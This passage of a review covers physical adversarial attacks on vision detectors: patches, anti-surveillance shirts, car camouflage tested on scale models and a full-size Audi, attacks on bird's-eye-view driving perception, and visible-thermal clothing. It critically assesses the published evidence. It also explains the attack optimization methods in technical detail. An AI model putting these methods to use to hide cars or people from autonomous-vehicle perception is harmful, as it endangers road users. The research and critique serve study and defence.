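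| Distance and viewing angle | Real photographs | Reconstructed scene | Pasted patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, less than 15° | 62.6 | 58.6 | 50.0 |
| Under 1 m, 45° or more | 0.2 | 0.0 | 59.9 |
| 1 to 3 m, 45° or more | 66.9 | 61.6 | 55.6 |
| 3 m or more, less than 15° | 24.7 | 42.2 | 13.9 |
| All views | 45.3 | 46.0 | 51.7 |

The pasted patch was wrong by 60 points for close views from the side. Across all views, the reconstruction was wrong by less than one point, but partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. At 3 metres and beyond, the reconstruction overestimated success by 15 to 17 points, so Yuan and Zhang rely mainly on nearer views.

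Success on the real photographs also varied in a way that angle and distance can't easily explain. At steep angles, it rose from almost zero within a metre to 67% between 1 and 3 metres. Presumably the two groups of photographs contain different mixtures of objects and backgrounds, some much easier to attack than others.

Yuan and Zhang then rendered 59 single-object scenes and 28 driving scenes with road signs. They optimized each patch for one view and found that it usually worked best near that view. For attacks meant to make an object disappear, they subtracted the rate of failures without a patch, which serves the same purpose as subtracting the rate for ordinary clothes. As the view changed, this adjusted rate fell faster in driving scenes than in single-object scenes. It also depended on which way the camera moved, since cars pass a roadside sign on one side. The detectors YOLOv8 and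 RT-DETR failed in different views of the same scenes. Larger patches generally worked better but still failed at long distances and steep angles.

A texture that covers the whole garment should depend less on one favourable viewing angle. But a change of place also changes the background and the distance and angles from which cameras usually film people. One video from each of ten places could therefore be a more useful test than ten videos from the same room.

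### Simon Weckert's Digital Camouflage

In August 2026 the Berlin artist Simon Weckert presented a loose, short-sleeved shirt covered in blurred green and pink blobs. It was a response to police cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a busy underground station. According to Upworthy's *Berlin is putting AI cameras on its streets*, police began installing about 30 cameras there in late August, with software that alerts officers to fights and other emergencies.

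Weckert (2026) writes on his project page, *Digital Camouflage*, that he trained the pattern with the open-source code for AdvTexture, the 2022 repeating texture. In Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance*, he describes repeatedly testing candidate patterns on the detector and adjusting them.

He believes the print works because its saturated colours strongly activate the network's early layers and its overlapping shapes break up the body's outline. This is plausible, but a low detection score doesn't show which features of the print caused it. The print also lies inside the outline and leaves the head, forearms and legs unchanged.

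In Weckert's video, the detector marks every passer-by as a "person" except the wearer. The detector was therefore working, but no passer-by wore a similar shirt with an unoptimized print for comparison. Weckert names the detector only as YOLO, a family with many versions, and gives no success rate. Four pictures on his page are labeled "KI Generiert" (German for "AI-generated"), so they aren't evidence that the real shirt works. The AdvTexture tests are a better guide to what a buyer might expect, including the steep drop in success at longer distances.

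Koebler (2026), a journalist at the news site 404 Media, tried the shirt himself. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, he describes standing in front of a camera connected to a large screen, which showed a green box around him. Holding the shirt up against his body made the box vanish, and lowering it brought the box back. He did this twice with the same result.

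Because the person, camera and place stayed the same, holding up the shirt almost certainly caused the change. But Koebler held the shirt instead of wearing it, so the test is closer to the one Thys and colleagues did with a cardboard square than to a test of a person walking in a shirt. The cloth also covered part of his body, and only a control shirt with a different print could show how much that mattered. A writer for Gizmodo reports a similar result with a browser-based detector, which boxed people far in the background but not the man at the front. This makes it less likely that a quirk of Weckert's setup explains the result, but it is still only an informal demonstration.

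None of this shows whether the shirt would work on the cameras at Kottbusser Tor. Reuter (2026) notes in *Künstler verwirrt KI-Überwachung mit Hypnose-Shirt* that nobody knows, and Weckert says the manufacturer's name is secret. Even if the software contains a version of YOLO, the manufacturer may have retrained it or combined its results over many frames. Several cameras may also film the wearer at once. If three cameras each missed the wearer 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would miss at the same moment only 73% of the time. Officers who receive an alert also look at the footage, where the shirt is easy to see.

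Weckert argues that people shouldn't trust the police system, because no outsider can test it and the shirt can defeat a widely used detector of the same general kind. He doesn't claim that the shirt defeats the police system itself. His argument is a good reason to demand independent tests of that system, but weak evidence that it would miss anyone.

### What the sellers claim

Weckert's shirt costs about $88, and Upworthy reports that part of the proceeds goes to digital civil rights groups. According to Fast Company Middle East, the crowdfunded brand noRecognition makes a broader claim, promising patterns that can confuse 11 computer vision models. Its founder, the security specialist Bill Swearingen, ran 31.7 million digital tests to find the patterns.

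A large number of tests means the search was long, but it isn't evidence that the chosen pattern works well. If a designer tried 31.7 million patterns on 20 pictures each, and every pattern had a true success rate of 50%, about 30 would evade detection in all 20 pictures by luck. The designer can correct for this by testing the chosen pattern again on new pictures, and then on film. TechSpot reports that Swearingen called noRecognition's first public test "effective", but that test used a pattern on a car, so it is weak evidence of how well a shirt would work.

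In The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend*, the makers of other brands mostly explain why people might want such clothes. Rachele Didero of Cap_able says that people can refuse cookies on a website but can't opt out of cameras in the street. Nicole Scheller of Urban Privacy says that adversarial fashion protects identity and raises awareness because it is eye-catching. A conspicuous pattern suits someone who wants to protest, but AdvCaT's designers tried to avoid one.

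The Week also describes these clothes as a defence against face recognition, which compares a face with stored ones, whereas a person detector finds bodies in a picture. A shirt that hides its wearer from YOLO leaves the face uncovered, and a separate face detector may still find it. The article quotes a warning from the technology site Digital Trends that a test on one object detector can't prove that clothing defeats face recognition in public.

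Quartz's *Anti-surveillance t-shirts don't fool security cameras* has an equally sceptical headline, although Xu and colleagues' T-shirt evaded YOLOv2 57% of the time on film. Both can be right, because the laboratory test used YOLOv2 rather than a security system. These doubts come from news outlets, not from independent experts who had tested the garments on sale. Retests by other researchers are firmer evidence, and AdvCaT did worse in several of them than in its designers' own tests.

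Reuter also cites unnamed critics who argue that such tricks work only briefly, because companies retrain their software on the new patterns, and that the clothes therefore give people a false sense of security. He compares this with the pandemic, when face recognition at first struggled with masks and then improved. The comparison is imperfect, because masks were so common that companies had to deal with them, while a few hundred unusual shirts may not justify the effort. But a printed shirt can't be changed to keep up with repeated software updates. Even an update made for other reasons could stop the pattern from working, and the wearer would probably never find out.

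## Tests on model cars and full-size vehicles

Researchers who test a vehicle texture outside a simulator usually put it on a toy car, which needs far less printed film than a real one. A 1:24 model has 1/576 of the car's surface area, so if the car has 15 square metres of paintwork, the stickers for the model would fit on half a sheet of A4 paper. Comparing six textures also takes only six toys, rather than six cars or six changes of wrap.

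### The case for using a model

A 1:24 model of a 4.8-metre car is 20 centimetres long. Side-on at a distance of 42 centimetres, it fills the same angle as the car does at 10 metres:

$$2\arctan\frac{0.1}{0.417}=2\arctan\frac{2.4}{10}\approx 27^\circ$$

The argument that a model can stand in for a car needs five premises:

1. An object's size and shape in a picture depend only on the directions from which its light reaches the camera.
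2. The model has the same shape as the car, and its pattern is smaller by the same factor.
3. Every spot on the model has the same brightness and colour as the matching spot on the car.
4. The surroundings look the same in both pictures.
5. The detector uses nothing except the picture.

If all five hold, the two pictures are identical, and so is the detector's output.

The premise about directions follows from simple geometry. The premise about the detector holds for YOLOv3 and other models that work on a single image. A system with several cameras also uses the known distances between them, so testing it on a model car would require shrinking the camera platform too. A good model car has nearly the right shape, but opaque windows or simplified wheels could change what the detector recognizes. The stickers also have to fit closely, because a 1-millimetre error on the model corresponds to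 2.4 centimetres on the full-size car.

### What doesn't shrink

Light and surroundings are harder to match, though direct sunlight is easy. The sun is about half a degree wide, so a shadow's edge is blurred by about 1% of the distance between the object and the surface. The blur is 2.2 centimetres for a post 2.4 metres from a car and 0.9 millimetres for a matching post beside the model, so it shrinks in proportion to the model.

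An indoor lamp doesn't work as well as sunlight because it lights the toy unevenly. If the lamp hangs 1 metre from the middle of the toy, in line with its length, the near end gets about 50% more light than the far end, while the sun lights both ends of a real car equally. A phone 15 centimetres tall, held 42 centimetres from the toy, also blocks and reflects light, as a panel 3.6 metres tall would if it stood 10 metres from a real car.

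Gloss depends on the material, not the size, so a model car with a matte sticker is a fair test of a full-size car covered in the same matte film, but not of one with a painted and varnished pattern.

Keeping the whole car in focus is harder at close range. Suppose a camera with a lens opening 4 millimetres wide and a focal length of 1,000 pixels focuses on the front of a car that points towards it. The rear would be blurred by about 0.1 pixels on the real car and about 3 pixels on the toy.

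Print resolution matters fairly little. A printer with 300 dots per inch makes dots 0.085 millimetres wide, equivalent to 2 millimetres on the full-size car. With the same camera at 10 metres, each pixel covers a 1-centimetre width of that car, or about five dots.

Fog doesn't scale down with the model either. In fog that limits visibility to 100 metres, about a third of the light from a car is lost over 10 metres, but less than 2% is lost over 42 centimetres, the equivalent distance for the toy. Matching the effect would take fog 24 times as thick. The ground, by contrast, is too coarse for the model, because a pebble 1 centimetre wide looks like a 24-centimetre rock beside it. A model would have to move at about 2 km/h to blur like a car at 50 km/h, but the model-car tests below used photographs of stationary toys.

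Detectors recognize model cars in ordinary paint, which supports using them in place of full-size cars, but only for unpatterned vehicles. Average precision doesn't show how confident the detector was. If it gives a real car a confidence of 0.95 and a model only 0.6, a pattern too weak to hide the real car could still hide the model.

### ACTIVE, FCA and RAUCA on larger models

These tests vary in scale. Liu and colleagues tested their multi-model texture on a 1:18 scale model, while Fang and colleagues projected their pictures onto small plastic scenes.

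For ACTIVE, Suryanto and colleagues 3D-printed two Tesla Model 3s at a scale of 1:10. One was plain, and the other had the version of their texture that had worked best against YOLOv3. They photographed each one 240 times with a phone, in five places, from eight directions, at three distances and from elevations of up to 30 degrees. They give the distances as 5 to 12.5 metres. These are probably full-scale equivalents, since a 1:10 model at 12.5 metres would look like a car at 125 metres. These are the AP@0.5 values in per cent:

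| Detector | Plain model | Model with ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 90.8 | 8.8 |
| MobileNetV2 | 80.8 | 26.3 |
| EfficientDet-D2 | 96.3 | 26.3 |
| YOLOX-L | 96.3 | 40.4 |
| YOLOv7 | 95.0 | 48.8 |

In the simulator, ACTIVE lowered the AP@0.5 on five unseen cars, including a Tesla Model 3, to 22.6% for YOLOv3 and 41.6% for YOLOv7. Compared with these results, the texture did better on the model car against one detector and worse against the other. The simulator also used higher camera angles, up to 45 degrees, and the printed texture may have differed from the simulated one. The physical test did not include a random pattern.

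Wang and colleagues claim that their FCA camouflage "can be easily painted or overlaid in the real world". For their RAUCA study, Zhou and colleagues put FCA, DAS, DTA, ACTIVE and their own texture each on a 1:12 model of the Audi E-Tron. They photographed each model 432 times, on an asphalt road and in an open square, at noon, in the afternoon and at night. The cameras were at 0, 30 and 60 degrees. To simulate fog, they put the models on an imitation road on a desk, switched on a smoke machine and took 120 more pictures of each.

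They give the camera distances as 5, 10 and 15 centimetres. That can't be right for a model about 40 centimetres long, which would not fit into the picture at 5 centimetres. They may have meant 5, 10 and 15 metres at full scale, or 42 to 125 centimetres from the model. These are YOLOv3's AP@0.5 values, with the afternoon included only in the average:

| Texture | Simulator | Model, average | Noon | Night | Smoke |
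|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| DAS | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| FCA | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| DTA | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| ACTIVE | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| RAUCA | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

Every texture except DAS worked better on the model car than in the simulator. Zhou and colleagues think they probably chose camera positions that made it easier for the textures to work. The simulator tests also included dense fog and near-darkness, so the two columns differ in more than whether the cars were rendered or real.

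RAUCA's advantage came mostly from the afternoon and night pictures. At noon it did no better than ACTIVE, and in smoke it did slightly worse than ACTIVE and DTA, although its training included fog. Zhou and colleagues say they couldn't keep the smoke equally thick. The 120 smoke pictures also show only 24 different views, five times each. The DAS model scored 0.07 higher than the plain one in smoke, which suggests that differences of this size may be due to chance.

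### R-PGA on a 1:24 Audi

Lou and colleagues tested R-PGA by putting stickers on a 1:24 model Audi Q5. They photographed the model from all sides, at elevations of 30 and 60 degrees and distances of 20 to 50 centimetres, equivalent to 4.8 to 12 metres for a full-size car. They took about 1,200 pictures of each texture in strong, normal and low light. The only detector they tested was YOLOv3, which they had also used to design R-PGA. The table gives YOLOv3's AP@0.5. GCAC is the gradient-calibration method of Liang and colleagues, and GRAC is a related method that models how light affects the paint.

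| Texture | Simulator | Toy, average | Strong light | Normal light | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.525 | 0.913 | 0.909 | 0.913 | 0.917 |
| DTA | 0.346 | 0.833 | 0.787 | 0.804 | 0.907 |
| GRAC | 0.152 | 0.627 | 0.614 | 0.450 | 0.816 |
| GCAC | 0.121 | 0.562 | 0.635 | 0.235 | 0.815 |
| RAUCA, end-to-end | 0.112 | 0.345 | 0.361 | 0.221 | 0.453 |
| ACTIVE | 0.193 | 0.328 | 0.347 | 0.243 | 0.396 |
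| R-PGA | 0.023 | 0.284 | 0.303 | 0.185 | 0.364 |

R-PGA had the lowest score under every lighting condition. On average, it beat the next-best method, ACTIVE, by 0.044. Lou and colleagues report a lead of 0.061 over the best rival, but they compare R-PGA with end-to-end RAUCA, which did worse than ACTIVE.

R-PGA was designed to cope with changing light. On the toy car it was stronger than ACTIVE, but its score rose by 0.18 between normal and low light, slightly more than ACTIVE's rise of 0.15.

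R-PGA cut the plain car's AP@0.5 by 96% in the simulator and by 69% on the toy. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the simulated pictures included much harder views and weather. The textures also ranked differently, with ACTIVE fifth of six in the simulator but second on the toy. At least two of the textures it overtook, GCAC and end-to-end RAUCA, have UV maps made for the Audi E-Tron and may have fitted the Q5 badly.

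The lowest camera elevation was 30 degrees, so this test provides little evidence of how R-PGA would work in traffic, where other cars' cameras are close to ground level.

Results for the same texture vary a lot between research groups. ACTIVE lowered YOLOv3's AP@0.5 to 0.09 on a 1:10 model, 0.23 on a 1:12 model and 0.33 on a 1:24 toy. With DTA, the AP was 0.34 at 1:12 and 0.83 at 1:24. Patterns may be harder to reproduce on smaller models, but the toys, lighting and camera positions also differed. Designers of competing textures ran every test except the 1:10 one, which ACTIVE's designers ran.

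### Camouflage against a map of the road

A driverless car typically has several cameras. A bird's-eye-view (BEV) model combines their pictures into one overhead map of the road. Each cell of the map holds numbers, called features, that describe what the model detected there. Other parts of the system use this map to draw 3D boxes around vehicles or to mark the area they occupy.

The group behind RAUCA and CNCA has designed a camouflage against such systems. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, call their method BEVCA. For every position of the two cars, it takes these steps:

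1. It works out where each of the six cameras is in relation to the camouflaged car.
2. It renders the car with the same texture for all six cameras and adds the scene's lighting with the network from CNCA.
3. It computes the map features $B_{\text{adv}}$ from these pictures, and the features $B_{\text{no}}$ from pictures of the same scene without the car.
4. It changes the texture to make the two sets of features more alike near the car.

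In symbols, it minimizes

$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in M}\left|B_{\text{adv},i}-B_{\text{no},i}\right|$$

plus a smoothness loss. The mask $M$ keeps only the part of the map within 15 metres of the car's distance and 15 degrees of its direction, and $N$ is the number of differences that aren't zero. If the loss reached zero, that part of the map would look like an empty road.

The mask is essential because many small changes away from the car can outweigh the large changes near it. Suppose a map has 10,000 values, and the car changes 300 of them by 1 and the rest by 0.05. The small changes add up to 485, more than the 300 from the area around the car, so the optimization would mostly target the wrong places. In the simulator, the texture made without the mask lowered the white-box model's average precision only from 0.618 to 0.612, while the texture made with it lowered the precision to 0.191.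 Using the detection scores as the loss, as most methods for making car textures do, gave 0.564.

Lyu and colleagues made the texture from 2,500 simulated scenes with an Audi E-Tron, using BEVFormer-base as the white-box model, and tested it on 500 others. Average precision (AP) here depends on how close the centre of the predicted box is to the true one on the ground, so the values aren't comparable with AP@0.5. For the models that mark occupied areas, the measure is the overlap (IoU) with the true area:

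| Model | Measure | Plain | CNCA | BEVCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base | AP | 0.618 | 0.567 | 0.191 |
| BEVFormer-small | AP | 0.721 | 0.626 | 0.285 |
| BEVFormer-tiny | AP | 0.514 | 0.404 | 0.381 |
| BEVFormer-base, both tasks | AP | 0.750 | 0.634 | 0.329 |
| BEVFormer-small, both tasks | AP | 0.634 | 0.523 | 0.331 |
| Lift-Splat-Shoot | IoU | 0.509 | 0.306 | 0.253 |
| Cross View Transformer | IoU | 0.609 | 0.401 | 0.307 |
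| SinBEVT | IoU | 0.570 | 0.360 | 0.273 |

Compared with the best older texture, Lyu and colleagues report average improvements of 36.2% for detection and 21.6% for marking areas, excluding the white-box model. These are relative reductions, not percentage points, and they vary by model, from 6% for BEVFormer-tiny to 54% for BEVFormer-small. The older textures, including CNCA, came from attacks on ordinary detectors, and Lyu and colleagues didn't adapt them to BEV models. The comparison doesn't include a random pattern.

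The researchers first retrained all the models briefly on 500 simulated scenes. Without this retraining, BEVFormer-base scored only 0.309 on the plain car, because it had learned from real streets, and BEVCA lowered that score to 0.080. Retraining BEVFormer-base on 500 scenes with the camouflage raised its AP on the camouflaged car from 0.191 to 0.615, so an operator who has the texture can largely defend that model against it.

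Another test covered distances from 10 to 40 metres and six directions, with 40 scenes for each combination. The average AP was 0.253, but individual combinations ranged from 0.001 to 0.641. The highest value, at 15 metres and 180 degrees, was higher than the plain car's average in the main test, so the texture may have had almost no effect there.

### The full-size Audi

For the physical test, Lyu and colleagues printed the UV map and stuck it to a full-size Audi. They also built a platform with six cameras, arranged as in nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. They collected 150 samples each of the car in plain paint, with CNCA and with BEVCA. They took the samples from various directions and distances, but don't list these or describe the light.

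The attack success rate is the share of cars that a model detected in plain paint but no longer detected with the camouflage, at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

| Model | CNCA | BEVCA | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base (white-box) | 30.0% | 49.6% | 19.6 |
| BEVFormer-small | 29.5% | 47.0% | 17.5 |
| BEVDet-R50 | 42.8% | 64.4% | 21.6 |
| BEVDet-R50-CBGS | 35.0% | 42.1% | 7.1 |

BEVCA averages 51.2% over the three black-box models, compared with 35.8% for CNCA. If each rate came from 150 independent samples, it would be uncertain by about 8 points, so the 7.1-point lead could easily be chance, but the other three leads probably couldn't. However, it's unclear how many cars each rate is based on. CNCA's unrounded rates against the two BEVDet models, 42.80% and 34.99%, don't correspond to any whole number of cars out of 150 or fewer, so the calculation must be more complicated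 than the definition suggests.

CNCA's 30% success rate against BEVFormer-base is surprising, because in the simulator it had lowered that model's AP by only 8%. The success measure may be part of the reason. If Lyu and colleagues compared boxes on the ground, a box of the right size that is shifted forward by a third of the car's length has an IoU of 0.5. Placing a 4.9-metre car slightly more than 1.6 metres too far forward would then count as a miss, although a driverless car would still brake.

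Some cars may also go undetected by chance, because a model that barely detects a car in one set of pictures may miss it in the next. A second set of samples of the plain car would have shown how often this happens. Without that set or a random pattern for comparison, all of CNCA's 30% could be due to chance, and BEVCA's own effect on BEVFormer-base could be between about 20 and 50 points.

BEVCA's simulated and physical results can't be compared directly because they use different measures. In the simulator, BEVCA reduced BEVFormer-base's AP by 69%. In the physical test, its success rate was 50%, meaning that half of the detected cars disappeared. Lyu and colleagues tested the two BEVDet models only on the real car. Their example pictures show correct boxes around other cars, scooters and pedestrians, so the models weren't failing altogether.

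### Which causes researchers have isolated

The clearest physical evidence concerns light level. Lou and colleagues used the same stickers in all three lighting conditions, and YOLOv3 detected the plain toy equally well in each. With GCAC on the toy, YOLOv3's AP@0.5 rose from 0.235 in normal light to 0.815 in low light, so the low light must have made the pattern itself less effective.

Other causes have been isolated only in simulators. Zhou and colleagues showed in simulation that modelling the scene's light makes a texture much stronger, but they tested only the finished texture on a model car. Lyu and colleagues altered simulated pictures after rendering. Strong compression made BEVCA more effective, lowering BEVFormer-base's AP from 0.191 to 0.113, while heavy blurring made it less effective, raising the AP to 0.283. Neither change had much effect on the AP for the plain car. Poor focus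 could therefore explain part of a texture's loss of effectiveness in physical tests, but compression probably doesn't.

For the full-size car, Lyu and colleagues blame distortion of the printed UV map and differences in lighting, and leave measuring these effects to later work. A colour chart printed on the same film, like the one Hu and colleagues printed on cloth, could distinguish ink errors from these two effects.

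These tests also don't isolate the effect of scale. Lyu's group tested CNCA at both sizes, but they used YOLOv3 and measured AP@0.5 on the 1:12 model car, while they used BEV models and measured a success rate on the full-size Audi. Testing the scale argument would require putting the same pattern on a car and an accurate model of it, with the same detector, film, light and viewing angles, and testing a random pattern at both sizes for comparison.

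## Whether a texture works on detectors it was not made for

Many of the high success rates in filmed tests come from testing a texture on the same detector it was optimized against. A person walking past an unknown camera depends on transferability, which is how well a texture optimized against one detector works on others.

### Why an attack carries over

Detectors learn from photographs which features indicate a person or a car, and many train on the same public collections. A pattern that disrupts a feature most detectors rely on should fool most of them, while one that exploits a quirk of a single network should fail on others. Hu and colleagues suspected, for example, that AdvTexture mainly attacked one of YOLOv3's three branches, and detectors built differently lack that branch.

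In their May 2026 paper on attacking several models at once, Liu and colleagues measure how much two detectors have in common by comparing their gradients for the same picture:

$$S(a,b)=\frac{g_a\cdot g_b}{\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between the loss gradients of detectors A and B, $g_a$ and $g_b$, is 1 if the same change to the paint lowers both losses fastest and −1 if opposite changes do. A small step against A's gradient, with step size $\eta$, changes B's loss by about $-\eta\,g_a\cdot g_b$. If the two gradients are equally long and their similarity is 0.3, the step lowers B's loss by about 30% as much as A's. If the similarity is zero, the step barely changes B's loss. The similarity changes as the texture changes, so it can't predict the final success rate exactly.

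### AdvCaT in 2023 and AdvTiles in 2026

Hu and colleagues made AdvCaT patterns against three detectors and tested each on six, in rendered images with an IoU threshold of 0.1. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Tested on | Random camouflage | Made against Faster R-CNN | Made against YOLOv3 | Made against Deformable DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.85 | 99.36 | 23.74 | 71.73 |
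| YOLOv3 | 3.31 | 28.21 | 94.59 | 23.26 |
| Deformable DETR | 5.76 | 65.11 | 27.28 | 88.77 |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.50 | 92.22 | 12.72 | 43.99 |
| YOLOv2 | 2.10 | 18.05 | 20.33 | 16.38 |
| DETR | 4.95 | 36.05 | 15.57 | 48.19 |

The pattern made against Faster R-CNN works almost as well on the closely related Mask R-CNN, but on YOLOv3 it succeeds only 28.21% of the time. The paper's main text gives 23.26% for YOLOv3, but the supplement's table lists that figure for the Deformable DETR pattern, so it was probably copied from the wrong entry.

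For the three detectors that appear as both source and target, patterns transfer about equally well in both directions: 65% and 72% between Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR, 28% and 24% between Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, and 27% and 23% between YOLOv3 and Deformable DETR. This fits the idea that transfer depends on what two detectors share. But a shared name is a poor predictor of transfer, since the YOLOv3 pattern evaded YOLOv2 only 20% of the time, hardly more often than the Faster R-CNN pattern did.

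All six detectors are now more than five years old. In 2026, Wang and colleagues tested AdvTiles on ten detectors, several of them much newer. The texture made against YOLOv8 evaded FCOS in 97.2% of images, YOLOv5 in 75.8% and YOLO26, released in 2026, in 63.2%. Wang and colleagues picked these three results from 90 possible combinations to illustrate strong transfer, so they are probably better than average.

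The result for FCOS is the hardest to interpret because the main paper doesn't report how often random camouflage evades that detector. Random camouflage evaded YOLOv5 12.8% of the time, so about 63 points of the 75.8% come from the optimization. FCOS may be easier to fool. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), FCOS had an AP@0.5 of only 64% on a rendered person wearing a random texture, compared with 89% for Faster R-CNN.

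### Training against several detectors

Hu and colleagues suggested that optimizing against several detectors at once would improve AdvCaT's transferability. Adding detectors doesn't always help, because fooling one may require a darker door while fooling another requires a lighter one. Liu and colleagues report that when they trained TACO, an older multi-model method, on very different detectors, it transferred worse than a single-model method.

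In their own method, for cars, they first choose the training detectors. They start with the two whose gradients are least alike, then keep adding the one that least resembles any detector already chosen. They ended up with YOLOv3 and three detectors built on the newer image networks ConvNeXt, Swin-T and ViTDet. In tests with only two training detectors, the closely related Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN did far worse than pairs that included YOLOv3, Swin-T or ViTDet. Adding a third and then a fourth detector improved transfer each time, but a fifth added very little.

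If a texture is made against only one detector, it seems better to pick a typical one. A texture made against Swin-T alone worked better on convolutional detectors than one made against YOLOv3 alone, although YOLOv3 is convolutional and Swin-T is a transformer. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Swin-T's gradients being more similar to those of the other detectors.

The optimization then lowers two kinds of loss. One is the confidence of every box that overlaps the car, whatever its label. The other acts on the detector's intermediate features, the numbers it computes for each part of the picture before it draws any boxes. For each layer of features, the program computes

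$$\ln(1+m^2+s)$$

where $m$ is the mean of the features on the car and $s$ is their standard deviation. The feature loss is the average of these values over the layers, so it is low when the car's features are weak and uniform. Different detectors should have more in common at this stage than in their final outputs, so Liu and colleagues expect the feature loss to help transfer. Removing it lowered the success rate by 13 points on unseen convolutional detectors and 15 on unseen transformers, but by 19 on the detectors used for training. It therefore seems to make the texture stronger in general, rather than helping transfer in particular.

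Finally, the method combines the detectors' gradients separately in each block of 16 by 16 texture points, since the detectors may agree about the roof and disagree about the door. If the columns of $G$ are the gradients for one block, it replaces them with

$$\tilde G=\sqrt{\bar\lambda}\;G\,(G^{\top}G)^{-1/2}$$

where $\bar\lambda$ is the average eigenvalue of $G^{\top}G$. The new gradients are all equally long and at right angles to each other. Take two detectors whose gradients have a length of 1 and point 120 degrees apart. A step along their plain average lowers each detector's loss by 0.25 per unit of step size. The formula turns the two gradients towards each other until they are 90 degrees apart, which raises this to 0.35. (Liu and colleagues write that the method shortens the step where detectors conflict, but in this example the step gets longer.) The method then gives more weight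 to the detectors that are harder to fool.

Applying the formula to the texture in blocks gave a success rate of 82% on unseen convolutional detectors, compared with 71% for applying it to the whole texture at once.

### The 1:18 test

Liu and colleagues printed the texture on matte film, put it on a 1:18 factory model of a car, and photographed it from various angles and distances. An image counts as a success if the detector's confidence in the car is below 50%:

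| Detectors | Simulator | 1:18 model | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four used for training | 76.81% | 65.71% | 11.1 |
| Unseen convolutional detectors | 82.08% | 72.76% | 9.3 |
| Unseen transformers | 79.99% | 70.63% | 9.4 |

They attribute the fall mainly to the CARLA simulator's scenes not matching the places where they took the photographs. They didn't test this, and the ink, the film and the camera could also have contributed. The fall is nearly the same for all three groups, so the texture transferred about as well on the model as in the simulator.

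The four detectors used for training are probably harder to fool than the average unseen one, so the results don't show that the texture works better on detectors it was not trained on. The test also lacks a success rate for plain paint or a random pattern, so the 65% to 73% may include cars that the detectors would have missed anyway. Apart from a smoothness loss, nothing in the method makes the texture look natural.

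Transfer varied a lot between two other vehicle textures. On a model Tesla, ACTIVE worked much worse against YOLOv7 than against YOLOv3. The camouflage against bird's-eye-view models worked about as well on three unseen models as on the one it was made for.

### Clothing for visible and thermal cameras

A second type of sensor is a harder obstacle for a texture than a second detector, because a printed pattern hardly appears in a thermal image. Some systems combine visible-light and thermal cameras by merging the images before detection (early fusion), the intermediate features (mid-fusion) or the final bounding boxes (late fusion). Others run an independent detector on each camera's images.

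*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, CVPR 2026) describes a shirt and trousers meant to evade both visible-light and thermal cameras. An earlier design laid a transparent heat-blocking film over printed fabric, but the film blocked 30% of the light and made the print harder to see. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by dividing the clothing into squares 25 millimetres wide, each either printed fabric or aluminium film. Aluminium gives off little heat radiation, so its squares look cold to a thermal camera next to fabric warmed by the body.

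This creates a problem for the optimizer, because a square with film can't have any colour except that of aluminium. The four values of square $i$ (red, green, blue and heat) are

$$X_i=p_i\,[r_i,g_i,b_i,t_{\text{body}}]+(1-p_i)\,[r_{\text{film}},g_{\text{film}},b_{\text{film}},t_{\text{film}}]$$

where $p_i$ is 1 for fabric and 0 for film. At each step, the program picks about 70% of the squares at random, fixes their material and adjusts their colours. For the rest, it freezes the colours and lets $p_i$ take values between 0 and 1, so that it can move gradually towards one material or the other. Without this alternation, the pattern evaded the visible-light detector in 48% of rendered images, compared with 99% with it. A straight-through method, the kind that AdvTiles uses to select its tiles, reached 92%, so the new technique is only a modest improvement over the best alternative.

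Five volunteers then tested the clothes in groups of two to four, indoors and outdoors, from morning to nightfall. A phone and a thermal camera filmed them from all sides at distances of 2 to 15 metres, which gave 5,220 pairs of pictures from 116 videos. The volunteers also wore ordinary clothes and clothes with a random pattern of print and film, or held an older patch designed for both cameras. These are the success rates in per cent, at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

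| Detector | Ordinary clothes | Random pattern | Older patch | Optimized clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 15.2 | 15.6 | 33.4 | 73.5 |
| Mid-fusion | 19.6 | 21.5 | 33.3 | 76.5 |
| Late fusion | 15.3 | 15.3 | 27.6 | 79.2 |
| Visible light only | 9.4 | 8.8 | 21.0 | 61.2 |
| Thermal only | 11.6 | 9.7 | 22.2 | 64.4 |

This is one of the better-controlled tests of adversarial clothing. The random pattern of aluminium squares did no better than ordinary clothes, so the optimization accounts for about 57 of the 71 percentage points that the adversarial clothes averaged when people wore them. In rendered images, they averaged 99.6%.

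The bottom two rows need careful interpretation. If an alarm goes off whenever either independent detector finds the wearer, the clothes have to evade both at once. That could happen in anywhere from 26% to 61% of images, depending on how often both detectors miss the wearer in the same image.

Zhu and colleagues also tested transfer in rendered images. A pattern made against the late-fusion detector evaded the early-fusion one 92.8% of the time, but the reverse happened only 11.2% of the time. So transfer also depends on how easily each detector is fooled, and the near-symmetry in AdvCaT's table isn't a general rule. No pattern made against a single fusion detector evaded the independent YOLOv11 detectors more than 1% of the time.

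A single pattern made against all the fusion types together evaded YOLOv11 96.2% of the time, but YOLOv11 was part of its training. On four systems that were not, it averaged 92%, only slightly better than the 88% averaged by the best pattern made against a single system. The table gives no rate for a random pattern on those four systems. One of them missed the wearer at least 87% of the time whatever the pattern was made against, so that system may be easy to evade.

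### Defences that look for a patch

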